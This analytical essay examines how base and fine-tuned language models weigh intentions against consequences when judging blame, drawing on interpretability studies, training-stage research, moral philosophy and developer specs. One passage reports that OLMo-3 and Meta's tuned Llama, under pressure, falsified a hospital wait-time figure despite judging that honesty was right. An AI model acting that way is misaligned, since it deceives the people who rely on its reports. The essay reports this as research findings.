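Uncertainty about these gaps depends mainly on the number of stories. If average ratings have a standard deviation of two points across stories, the gap between two separate sets of 40 stories has a standard error of 2 × √(2/40), or about 0.45 points. On that assumption, chance could easily explain the base models' gaps but not the tuned models' gaps, so the contrast between base and tuned versions still holds.

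### Replacing the activations at one layer

To find where tuning had introduced the effect, Raimondi and colleagues used layer patching. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which reads the activations left by the layers before it and adds to them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a story through the base model and save its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the same story through the tuned model, but replace its activations after that layer with the saved ones.
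3. Let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation, and record the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories, calculate the gap, and repeat the procedure for every other layer.

At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from fine-tuning and is located in particular middle-to-late layers, and that developers could remove it without retraining.

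The conclusion about location is weaker than it looks. The activations after layer 11 contain the results of layers 1 to 11, so patching them in combines the first 11 layers of the base Llama with the last 21 of the tuned one. A gap of zero shows that the later tuned layers don't produce the effect when they start from the base model's activations. The change responsible for it could be in any of the first 11 layers, or in how the earlier and later layers work together.

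The method was also almost certain to produce a small gap at some layer. Patching after the last layer gives the tuned model the base model's nearly finished answer, so the gap there should be close to the base model's own. Picking the layer with the smallest gap makes the method look even better. In Llama, the patched gap was smaller than the base model's 0.24, which would also happen if the patched model gave every story the same number. Testing components on the same examples used to find them makes them look more specialised than they are, a related problem that Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) warn about in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*.

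The benchmark scores suggest that patching restores a good deal of the base model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all three patched models scored closer to the base version than to the tuned one. Mistral scored 59.5 per cent as a base model, 53.4 after tuning and 59.3 after patching. But patching lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent. Raimondi and colleagues report an average loss of about one percentage point or less, but Mistral's average combines a large gain with a large loss.

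A narrower test would replace only what a single layer adds, leaving the earlier layers' contributions in place. Researchers could also put the tuned model's activations into the base model to see whether the effect appears there.

### Whether base models lack the effect or can't express it

Base models may handle a request for a number from 0 to 10 poorly. Suppose a base model uses the story in a fraction q of its answers and otherwise picks a number regardless of the story. Then:

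measured gap = q × underlying gap

If the base Llama had the same underlying gap as the tuned version, 1.60, but used the story in 15 per cent of its answers, its measured gap would be the observed 0.24. The same explanation would require Mistral to use the story in under 4 per cent of its answers, which is harder to believe. Still, the base models' averages all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, as one might expect from models that often ignore the story.

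The activations that Raimondi and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. At the end of the prompt, the tuned models' activations differed between harmful and helpful stories, while the base models' hardly differed at any layer. A base model that isn't using the story to choose a number might represent little of its moral content at that point, even if it had done so earlier. A simple check would be to ask whether Bill *knew* that the gadget would kill babies. The story states that he did, so a model that can use the scale should answer close to 10.

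Other research suggests that base models do respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues gave 14 models, half of them base models, phrases that differed by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and measured which judgment the models favoured as a continuation. In every model they found attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, whose output shifted the judgment. Removing the ten heads identified in each model reduced the preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter.

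The same heads contributed to judgments of rudeness, imprudence and bad reasoning, and of phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person. If a model uses some of the same components to judge bad luck and bad conduct, a harmful outcome could plausibly affect its verdict on the person who caused it, even in a base model. Liga and colleagues didn't test this, because their phrases don't separate what someone intended from what resulted.

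Motives become detectable early in pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Some test sentences described the same act with a different motive, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Others changed the consequence, the target of the act or a person's role. A probe trained on all four kinds of change began to work about 5,000 steps into the model's training, compared with 1,000 steps for a probe that only had to detect morally loaded words.

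A classifier that ignored word order reached 63 per cent accuracy, so single words could partly give away the answer. But probes trained on three kinds of sentence also worked on the fourth, which shared almost no telltale words with them. The sentences don't separate intention from outcome the way the four-case design does. In one "consequence" sentence, a man kept a secret "to keep his sister hurt", which describes a purpose as much as a result.

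Later training can change how strongly a model's internal moral distinctions affect its answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven pairs of base and tuned models. All seven base models distinguished breaches of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from breaches of social convention. Pushing the activations towards one of these concerns moved answers to a moral questionnaire about three times as far in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B as in its base version, and 20 times as far in the tuned Mistral 7B. In the Qwen models, tuning reduced the effect. The Llama and Mistral results fit the idea that tuning makes models rely more on distinctions they learned in pretraining, but their base versions may also have responded weakly because they handle questionnaires badly.

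### What a larger side-effect gap means for blame

Even if tuning creates the side-effect effect, the ratings measure how models attribute intentions, not how much weight models give intentions when assigning blame. A model that shows the effect counts a bad result twice, which can make it look less sensitive to intentions.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in Gemma 27B rises from 0.04 to 0.61. If a judge adds two points of blame for a harmful intention and one for a harmful outcome, this increase would raise the outcome effect from 1.08 points to 2.21 and lower the intention share from 0.65 to 0.47, even though the judge's weights stay the same. Like the chairman example, this is only an illustration, but it shows why these results don't support the claim that tuning makes models favour intentions.

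### Tuning and moral advice

Evidence from a different kind of moral question also points to tuning. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with several samples of people on dilemmas about what to do, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models recommended inaction more often than people did (omission bias). Unlike people, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

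Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was further trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. Maier attributes the biases to training on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

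Adding Centaur to the comparison between a base model and a chatbot shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. But Centaur was trained to imitate participants in experiments, and people don't share the yes–no bias, so its training could have removed a latent tendency in the base model. The comparison also treats chatbot training as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of example answers from those of preference data.

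These biases concern advice, not verdicts on conduct, but they can distort measurements of verdicts. A tuned model that leans towards "no" will seem harsh when asked whether an act was permissible and lenient when asked whether the person deserves blame. A researcher who compares base and tuned versions with only one wording could mistake this bias for a change in moral judgment.

### Changing the data or the base model

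Fine-tuning can take several forms, and Nie and colleagues had already found that models with similar training could differ in their moral judgments. Raimondi and colleagues leave open how much example answers and preference data each contribute. They also suggest the mixed explanation, that tuning may amplify asymmetries that were present but suppressed after pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested for such latent tendencies by swapping training data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained separate copies of each model on its own example answers and on the other model's, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the effect of how a choice is framed. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers.

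Their results for belief bias show that a near-zero score in a base model can mislead. Belief bias is the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgments of whether an argument is valid. On one measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03. After the original tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the example answers, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive ones. The direction of the bias therefore depended mainly on the base model, although neither base model showed much bias before tuning.

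A near-zero side-effect gap in a base model therefore doesn't prove that the tuning data supplied the effect. But the grouping by base model was loose, scoring 0.10 on a measure where 1 means clearly separate groups, compared with 0.03 for grouping by example answers. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so pretraining text may not be the only reason for the difference. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike in design.

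Results on models' own conduct suggest the opposite. For *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson asked models which option a person should choose in a difficult situation and, separately, what they would do in that person's place. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital whose average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that funds her job requires a figure below 30. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

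Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 also acted against its own judgment under pressure. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same base model, showed no detectable gap between judgment and action, so the base model alone can't explain this behaviour. In OLMo-3, the gap was already there after training on example answers. Preference training didn't enlarge it, and reinforcement learning added at most a little.

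The same experiments show that prompt format can affect comparisons of base and tuned models. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When there was no pressure, omitting these markers reversed the direction of the measured gap in OLMo-3 and Tulu 3, but not in Meta's model. Giving base and tuned models the same plain text, as Raimondi and colleagues did with their fixed prompt, may therefore misrepresent some tuned models.

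*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of successive training stages, and it concerns opinions on public issues. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on different sets of example answers, then on preference data, saving checkpoints throughout. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration, and GPT-4o classified its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

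The example answers quickly set the models' stances. On immigration, training a small Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged. The data leaned the same way, with 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones supportive.

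Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini by Engels and colleagues, which attributes the model's safety properties to example answers, so the pattern may extend beyond small open models. A model can take a stance on immigration directly from an example, but how far it excuses a well-meaning person may depend less on explicit examples than on what the base model has learned about people. The evidence suggests that cognitive biases come mainly from the base model and stances mainly from the examples, but nobody has shown whether the weighting of intentions is more like a bias or a stance.

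### What preference data rewards

Preference training changed the models' stances much less in most cases, probably because of the data. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two widely used collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone. A model can't learn much from such pairs about which stance to take.

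The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO, a common method that trains directly on preference pairs, moved stances strongly towards the preferred side if the example answers had already leaned that way, and only part of the way if they hadn't. PPO, which uses a separate model to score answers and penalises large departures from the earlier version of the model being trained, hardly moved stances. Preference data can therefore change values, but the effect depends on the contrast within the pairs and on the training method.

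*Value Imprint* (2024) found that information-seeking and knowledge were the most common values in the preference data it examined, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. The data are therefore less likely to contain many explicit lessons about forgiving people who mean well, but they could still have an indirect effect. Raters may prefer a gentle tone, and a model that learns to be gentle might also become more lenient.

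Neither audit compares how preferred and rejected answers treat people's intentions. To do that, a researcher could collect pairs that judge someone who caused harm, and record whether each answer excuses the person. Only pairs that disagree carry a signal:

preference for excusing = share where only the preferred answer excuses − share where only the rejected answer excuses

Suppose only the preferred answer excuses the person in 13 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer does so in 7 per cent, giving a preference for excusing of 6 percentage points. This preference needs to be calculated separately for people who meant well and people who meant harm, because a model trained on the pairs learns to weigh intentions more heavily only if the preference is stronger for people who meant well.

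### An experiment that would separate the stages

Researchers can now use open models to measure how a model weighs intentions against consequences after every stage of training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that the developers of Tulu 3 8B released separate versions after training on example answers, after training on preference data and after reinforcement learning. Meta's own tuned model starts from the same Llama 3.1 base, so researchers can use it to compare a second training recipe. OLMo-3 also has checkpoints from pretraining.

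Each version would judge the same new stories in the four-case design, with independent evidence of what the person meant. The researcher would calculate the intention effect, the outcome effect and the intention share after each stage, and separately ask what the person had intended. The explanations then predict different results:

| Source of the weighting | Base model | After example answers | After preference data |
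|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Already present | Little change | Little change |
| Example answers | Weak or absent | Appears or grows | Little change |
| Preference data | Weak or absent | Weak or absent | Appears or grows |
| Latent tendency from pretraining | Weak in answers | Grows with most sets of examples | May grow further |

To give base models a format they can handle, the researcher could show them a few solved examples on unrelated subjects and then compare the probabilities of two continuations, such as "deserves blame" and "doesn't deserve blame", rather than ask for a number. The researcher should test tuned models both in this format and with their usual chat markers. Asking what Cindy thought was in the glass checks whether a model has followed the story, and this check matters most for base models.

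New training is needed to tell whether the intention share comes mainly from the example answers or from a latent tendency left by pretraining. The experiment would train each of two base models separately on each of two sets of example answers, as Itzhak and colleagues did, with several random seeds for each combination. If the intention share follows the examples, they are the main source, but if it follows the base model, the main source is pretraining, even when the base versions' own answers showed little difference.

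The last part would take a version of the model trained only on example answers and train copies of it on three different sets of preference pairs. In the first set, the preferred answer would blame well-meaning people less than the rejected one. The second set would swap the preferred and rejected answers. In the third, both answers would assign the same blame, but the preferred one would be worded more kindly. If the third set also raised the intention share, a preference for kind wording would be enough to change how a model weighs intentions, even though no rater had preferred a more lenient verdict.

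## What weighting a model should have

A model that weighs intentions differently from people isn't necessarily wrong. The models that excused patients for not knowing that smoking damages the kidneys may have judged better or worse than the people who didn't excuse them. Deciding which requires a view about what an outcome can legitimately change in a moral judgment. Philosophers disagree about this, but less than they seem to once we separate how much a fact should count from what it is evidence of.

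### Kant and the control principle

*Moral luck in investment contexts* (Max and Uhl, 2023) traces the case against moral luck to Immanuel Kant. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Kant held that only a good will is good without limitation, and that luck shouldn't affect how we judge a person. He wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel. But he thought the person must use every means within their control, not merely wish for a good result, so his argument does little to excuse someone who means well but takes no care.

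Philosophers now usually discuss a more general rule, the control principle. As Kneer and Machery put it, people are morally responsible only for the features of their actions that are under their control. Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers, controlled whether they drove but not who was playing in the snow, so under the principle they are equally blameworthy.

Thomas Nagel argued that the control principle, applied consistently, leaves almost nothing to judge. He distinguished four kinds of luck: in results, in the situations people face, in their temperament, and in the earlier causes of their choices. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Nagel thought that we can't give up the control principle or live by it, and he didn't conclude that we should blame people for their luck.

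In one reply, Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. Peter is to blame for a death and Hal isn't, but Peter is no more blameworthy than Hal. This works well for results but is harder to accept for character and circumstances, since it seems to imply that a great many people are as blameworthy as the camp officer because of what they would have done in his place. The four-case design avoids this problem because it compares people with the same intention and different results.

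### Williams and the driver's regret

Bernard Williams thought morality could not be kept free of luck. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Whether the choice was justified depends on whether he becomes a great artist, which nobody can know when he leaves. Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing.

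But other people try to console the driver and tell him it wasn't his fault, which counts against reading this as blame. They can think he ought to feel terrible without thinking he did anything wrong. A defender of Williams could answer that what someone has done is part of their life whether or not they chose it, and that a morality that considers only choices leaves this out. That seems right about how the driver sees his own life, but it gives a third party, including a language model, no reason to blame him more.

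Williams and Nagel both relied on the idea that people judge the unlucky more harshly, but most of Kneer and Machery's participants didn't do so once they compared the two cases. Max and Uhl report some contrary evidence. They asked 367 Americans about Amanda Roberts, a financial director who buys complex products tied to the oil price. On an immorality scale from 0 to 100, participants rated her behaviour 31 on average when the investment made a profit and 37 when it made a loss. In a second study, participants judged the investment before hearing the result and could then revise their answer. They changed their judgment when the outcome was bad, which Max and Uhl take to mean that people consciously let outcomes affect their judgments.

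It may mean something weaker. The story doesn't say how risky the products were, so a loss could reasonably suggest that Roberts had gambled with the bank's money. The first difference was also only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Blame as something people do

Consequentialists hold that acts are right or wrong because of their effects, and blaming someone is an act too. On this view, which J. J. C. Smart defended in 1961, the reason to blame Peter is that it makes him and others less likely to drive drunk. Since Hal is just as likely to drive drunk again, we have as much reason to blame him.

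The same view can justify penalties that depend on results. If a careless act causes harm one time in ten, a $1,000 fine imposed only when harm results costs a careless person $100 per act on average, the same as a $100 fine for every careless act. Police can also detect crashes more easily than near misses. Hal and Peter could therefore receive different penalties even though they are equally to blame.

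P. F. Strawson objected in 1962 that the consequentialist view misunderstands blame. People resent an injury because it shows ill will or disregard, and someone who blames only to improve behaviour is managing a person as one might manage a dog. The view also seems to allow blaming the innocent whenever that would do some good. Consequentialists usually reply that such a practice would defeat itself, because people have no reason to behave well if good behaviour doesn't protect them from blame. They can also distinguish whether a person deserves blame from whether anyone should voice it.

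The distinction between judging fault and voicing blame matters more for a chatbot than for a friend. A friend responds to one person, while a model that habitually excuses carelessness gives the same excuse to everyone who describes a similar case. Because voicing blame has effects, a model should choose its words carefully, but it should still be accurate about who was at fault.

### Outcomes and what people owe

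A fourth position uses outcomes to decide how much a person owes afterward, but not how wrong the act was. Hal and Peter did the same wrong, but Hal has to pay for a tree, while Peter killed a child and owes her family whatever apology, support and compensation can do for them. This explains why Peter seems to have so much more to answer for, without implying that he is the worse man.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked in 1995 why the debt should depend on luck if the blame doesn't. Suppose 200 people are equally careless and 20 of them each cause $10,000 of damage. Those 20 pay $10,000 each and the other 180 pay nothing, although all 200 could have covered the damage by paying $1,000 each. The usual answer is that the victim's claim is against the person who injured them, not against careless people in general. Liability insurance also spreads the cost roughly as Waldron's example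 suggests, which weakens the objection somewhat.

The control principle and this account of repair together seem the most defensible basis for a model's verdicts. On this basis, a model would judge wrongness and blame by what the person meant, knew and did about the risk, and judge what they owe by what happened. Punishment is harder, because many people want it to depend on the outcome even after comparing cases, and the consequentialist argument gives them a credible reason.

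### What harm reveals about care

Even a judge who gives outcomes no weight can have good reason to react to them. Suppose 20 per cent of people in some situation are careless. Carelessness leads to harm 10 per cent of the time, and care leads to harm 1 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 people, 200 are careless and 20 of those cause harm, while 800 are careful and 8 of those cause harm. By Bayes' rule:

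P(careless | harm) = 20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 0.71

P(careless | no harm) = 180 / (180 + 792) ≈ 0.19

Learning that harm occurred raises the probability that the person was careless from 20 to about 71 per cent. If a judge gives 3 points of blame for carelessness and none for harm itself, the expected blame is 2.1 points after harm and 0.6 after a harmless ending. An experiment would therefore record an outcome effect of about 1.6 points, even though the judge gives no weight to outcomes themselves.

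If the case already states how careful the person was, the outcome gives no further evidence of their care. A judge who uses outcomes only as evidence of care should therefore reach the same judgment whatever the outcome. If the outcome still changes a real judge's judgment, that judge is either giving weight to the outcome itself or making an error.

In many cases, there is some evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports that the person was careful. The probability of carelessness drops to under 3 per cent. Learning that harm occurred then raises it to about 22 per cent, because harm is ten times as likely after carelessness and so multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten. A model should therefore react less to a bad outcome as the evidence of care gets better, but it shouldn't necessarily stop reacting.

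Unlike hindsight bias, this inference is about what the person did and not how large the risk was. It has limits that are easy to miss:

- Of the 28 people who caused harm, 8 were careful. A judge who treats harm as proof of carelessness wrongs more than a quarter of them.
- The argument depends on harm being much likelier after carelessness. If a storm would have caused it either way, the harm reveals nothing.
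- Severity matters only if carelessness makes severe harm likelier than mild harm. Whether a speeding car hits a bin or a child usually says little more about the driver.

### What a claim of good intentions is worth

The same arithmetic applies to what people say about themselves. Suppose 70 per cent of people who caused some harm meant well, and 95 per cent of those say so. Of the people who didn't mean well, 80 per cent say so too. Then:

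P(meant well | says so) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

Someone's claim to have meant well raises the probability that they did by only about three percentage points, because nearly everyone makes that claim. Not making it is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 0.035 / 0.095, or about 37 per cent.

Suppose a judge adds 2 points of blame for a harmful intention, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the intention was harmful. Before hearing any claim about the intention, the judge should add 0.60 points on average. After hearing a claim that it was harmless, the judge should add 0.53. A judge who simply believes the claim goes from 0.60 to zero, a change more than eight times as large. Both judges give intention the same weight and differ only in how much they trust the speaker.

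A claim deserves more trust when it can be checked, because fewer dishonest people would risk making it. Cindy might say, for example, that she ordered from the list of alcohol-free drinks, which Valerie could check with the bar. If 95 per cent of well-meaning people but only 30 per cent of ill-meaning people would say this, the probability that Cindy meant well rises to 88 per cent. A record made at the time is stronger evidence. Suppose half of well-meaning people and 5 per cent of ill-meaning people could produce something like Cindy's message to a friend. Added to her original, vaguer claim, the message raises the probability to about 97 per cent.

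The percentages here are invented. The real ones vary with what the speaker has to lose, and nobody knows them for the disputes people bring to chatbots. But giving little weight to a bare claim of good intentions doesn't justify suspecting the speaker. The judge in this example still thinks the speaker more likely than not meant well, mainly because most people did.

### Whose verdicts to match

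To train or test a model on such cases, a developer needs a standard to compare it with. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits even if it didn't match a particular answer.

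The choice of standard would change what a model should conclude about Anna and Beth, the two mothers who each left a son beside the bath.

| Standard | What it implies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average verdicts of people who see one case | Blame Anna more (d = 0.39) | Includes hindsight bias and guesses about care |
| Verdicts of people who compare both cases | Blame them equally, as 87% did | Researchers have tested few kinds of case this way |
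| Legal standards | Equally negligent, but Anna may face a penalty and Beth none | Differ between countries, and suit few private quarrels |
| A stated plurality of views | Explain who would distinguish them and why | Can become a way to avoid answering |

The first standard, people's average verdicts, is the easiest to measure and probably the worst to copy. These verdicts vary with the population and the question, and a model that matched them would share a bias that most people reject when they notice it. They can still help predict how people will react, which is a different task from judging.

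Verdicts people give after comparing cases are better evidence of what they think on reflection. A developer using these verdicts has to choose between matching the average and matching the majority. Because a minority blamed Anna more, a model trained to give the average would also blame her slightly more, a verdict hardly anyone holds. Matching the majority makes more sense when the model gives a single answer. The majority can be wrong, so its agreement with the control principle supports the principle but doesn't prove it.

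One advantage of legal standards is that legislators and judges have argued over them in public. These standards define negligence by the risk beforehand, but the penalty often depends on the result. In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis tried to make sense of punishing successful attempts at murder more than failed ones. He compared the practice to a lottery in which everyone who tries to kill runs the same risk of the heavier sentence. If the lottery is fair, the law treats equally guilty people equally in one sense, even though only some of them get that sentence. Lewis was unsure whether such a lottery is just. Even if it is, that would justify the difference in punishment, but it gives no reason to think that someone who succeeds in killing is worse than someone who tries and fails.

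Snoswell and colleagues favour a version of the fourth standard. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct verdict to match. They want evaluators to examine the quality of a model's reasoning, its consistency and its "steerability", meaning how well it can adopt a different moral outlook when a user or developer asks. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested steerability.

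A model should present more than one view on some questions, but not on everything people disagree about. Two people may disagree about Ms Russel, the strawberry farmer, because only one of them thinks deaths call for more punishment. That is a moral disagreement, and a model can fairly describe both sides. But if they disagree because one of them overestimates how likely the flood was, a model shouldn't present that mistake as a difference of values.

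The most reasonable default is probably for a model to follow the verdicts people reach on reflection about wrongness and blame, apply the law to legal questions, and describe the disagreement where it remains after comparison, as it does for punishment. This doesn't require the model to give intention the same share of the weight in all four kinds of verdict.

### How the task changes the answer

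Suppose Cindy's cocktail did contain alcohol and Valerie crashed. Cindy says she thought it was alcohol-free. How a model should use these facts depends on who is asking and what will happen because of the answer.

If Cindy asks for advice, a verdict on her is seldom the most useful part of the reply. The model can find out how careful she was by asking what she ordered and whether she checked. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for developers' guidelines. Under that text, a model would often ask such questions before giving advice, and would act as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". Researchers have rarely tested whether models can tell when they need more information. Only 3 of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed examined this.

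Asking about the bar menu could improve the accuracy of a model's verdict more than any change to how it weighs intentions against consequences, because the model would no longer have to guess from the crash how careful Cindy was. The crash still matters to the advice because it determines what Cindy should now do for Valerie, and the model should tell her that even if she was blameless.

Suppose Cindy posts online that a certain bottled cocktail is alcohol-free, and it isn't. If 10,000 people read the post and one in a thousand drinks the cocktail before driving, ten drivers are at risk whether Cindy lied or misread the label. A moderator should therefore decide whether to remove the post based on the harm it is likely to do, and shouldn't wait for a crash. Suspending Cindy's account is a sanction, so her intention is relevant to that decision. The post alone is little evidence of what she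 meant, but if she posts it again after a correction, there is much better evidence that she knows it is false.

A model that assists a court has to weigh intentions and consequences as the law does, not by its own standard. In the Massachusetts example, a model that treated Hal and Peter alike because Kant would have would not help a judge. It should report that they were equally careless and that the law penalizes the death far more heavily. The danger is that the death will also affect the model's assessment of their carelessness, as the flood did with several models from 2023.

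Courts can keep the result from a model more easily than from a person. A clerk can give a model only the facts up to the moment of the act and ask about negligence, then use a separate session for causation and damages. The model may still infer that harm occurred, because few negligence cases reach court without it. This method also prevents the model from using the harm as legitimate evidence of carelessness, so it works best when there is good direct evidence of what the person did.

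In a mediation between Cindy and Valerie, a ruling on blame may help least. Each will say she meant well. The mediator should give both claims equal credit unless the evidence favors one, and can leave the question open while they discuss who pays for the car. Withholding a verdict is a fault when a user sincerely asks for one, but it can be part of a mediator's job. A mediator should not, however, tell Cindy in private that she did nothing wrong and then tell Valerie the same about herself. Models that clear whichever side is telling the story risk doing this when the two people consult them separately.

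### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

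The intentions here are mainly those of the people instructing the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision.

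That guidance is about helping someone act, and it doesn't settle how to judge someone who has already acted. It does suggest some caution about assuming motives. If a story gives no motive for a whistleblower and a model assumes they wanted to help, the model is also deciding privately what someone wanted.

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's guidance on harm also requires models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The law applies the same standard to negligence. It would be odd for a model to apply that standard to its own conduct but judge Ms Russel by a flood that nobody foresaw, though the guidance on a model's own actions doesn't by itself rule this out.

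Two other parts of the Spec apply more directly to verdicts. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't want the model to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The model may take a side when someone asks it to, and should otherwise approach questions objectively. So a user who asks whether they were in the wrong can get a direct answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

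Guidance on trust could affect a model's verdicts. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version of the spec, from May 2024, told models by default to assume the best intentions from the user or developer. This is sensible for most requests, since little goes wrong if a model helps someone whose motives are mixed. But a model that applied the same rule when judging past conduct would treat the 73 per cent in the example above as 100 per cent.

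In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI also says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because it worries this would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to blame. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same model who was in the wrong, the way it weighs intentions could influence the way they do. This is a reason for a model to explain what its verdict depends on, so that a user who weighs things differently can reach a different verdict.

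Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue than OpenAI's Spec, which Mowshowitz describes as principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million means harm, because they are so dangerous, and answer others even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm.

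Here intention counts only insofar as it makes harm likely, which is close to the consequentialist view. This works for deciding whether to help a stranger, but much less well for judging Cindy. If she can show what she believed, the proportion of other people in her position who meant harm shouldn't determine the verdict on her.

A developer could write a testable rule for how a model assigns blame. If a story states what the person knew and what precautions they took, the model should assign the same blame whether or not harm followed, but its answer about what the person owes should depend on whether it did. If the story leaves out the precautions, the model may assign more blame when harm followed, but it should state that it is inferring carelessness and withdraw the extra blame if told that the person took care.
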